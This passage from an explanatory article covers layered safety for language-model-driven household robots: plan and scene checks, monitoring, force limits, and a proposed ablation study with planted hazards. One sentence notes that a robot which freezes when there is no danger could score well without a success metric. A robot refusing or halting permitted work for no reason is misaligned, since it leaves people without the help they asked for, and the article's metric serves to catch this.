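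Kim and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about an instruction may call for a question, whereas a reliable warning of failure may justify stopping, going back a few steps or giving control to a person. They also warn that a threshold calibrated for one task, robot and set of sensors may not be valid for another.

Language models can be too slow for the fastest of these decisions. Thumm and colleagues report that their GPT-4 model took 29 seconds on average to answer a request. Newer models can be much faster, but Kim and colleagues describe systems that plan once or twice a second and use a separate, faster controller to correct contact more than 20 times a second.

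That controller can enforce the last addition, limits on force and motion. Thumm and colleagues' robot has three modes. One stops the arm before any contact with a person, another lets it touch people at low speed, and the third makes it yield so that contact forces stay low. The limits work without the robot understanding the scene. They also slow the robot, and when participants could choose between three sets of controller settings, nobody chose the slowest.

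Another system in Kim and colleagues' survey ends a trial if the force exceeds 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg object, on three consecutive readings. Some controllers have a mathematical proof that the force will stay below a limit, but the proof depends on a model of the contact, and friction and soft objects are hard to model. The limit also has to suit the object, because one that protects a person's hand may still let the robot crush a bag of chips.

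### Measuring the harm each layer prevents

If a third of all dangers weren't visible in the plan, a check that caught 99% of the rest would catch 66% of the total. None of these studies measures the share of dangers that aren't visible in the plan, and their scores can't simply be combined, because each study used different tasks and counted different things.

A better test would run one robot through the same household tasks with each layer switched on or off. With four layers, that makes 16 versions. The researchers would plant hazards of four kinds, using dummies with force sensors in place of people:

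| Where the danger comes from | Example | Layer that should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| the choice of actions | leaving a knife beside a child whom the robot has seen | plan check |
| a missing or wrong fact | a child behind the counter when the robot plans | scene check |
| a change during the task | a child who walks in while the robot is carrying the knife | monitoring |
| the movement itself | a grip that is too tight | limits on force and motion |

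For each layer, the main result would be

harm with every other layer on − harm with all four layers on.

The researchers should also measure each layer alone, since two layers may prevent the same accidents. Suppose 1,000 runs with no protection cause 200 injuries, and the plan check alone reduces this to 120. With the other three layers on, adding the plan check reduces injuries from 50 to 30. The plan check then prevents 80 injuries by itself but only 20 that the other layers would have missed. If that second figure were close to zero for serious injuries, the critics who say plan checks come too early would have a strong case for putting the effort elsewhere.

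The record of each run should also include whether the robot finished the task. Kim and colleagues distinguish safe from unsafe success and safe from unsafe failure, which would prevent a robot that freezes when there is no danger from getting the best score. Measuring the rate of rare injuries would take many runs. Even 3,000 runs without an injury would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000 runs.

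Observation should continue after the robot has finished. If it ended when the robot let go of a knife, the test would not record a child picking the knife up ten minutes later. It would also not measure the benefit of a plan check that led the robot to put the knife in a drawer.
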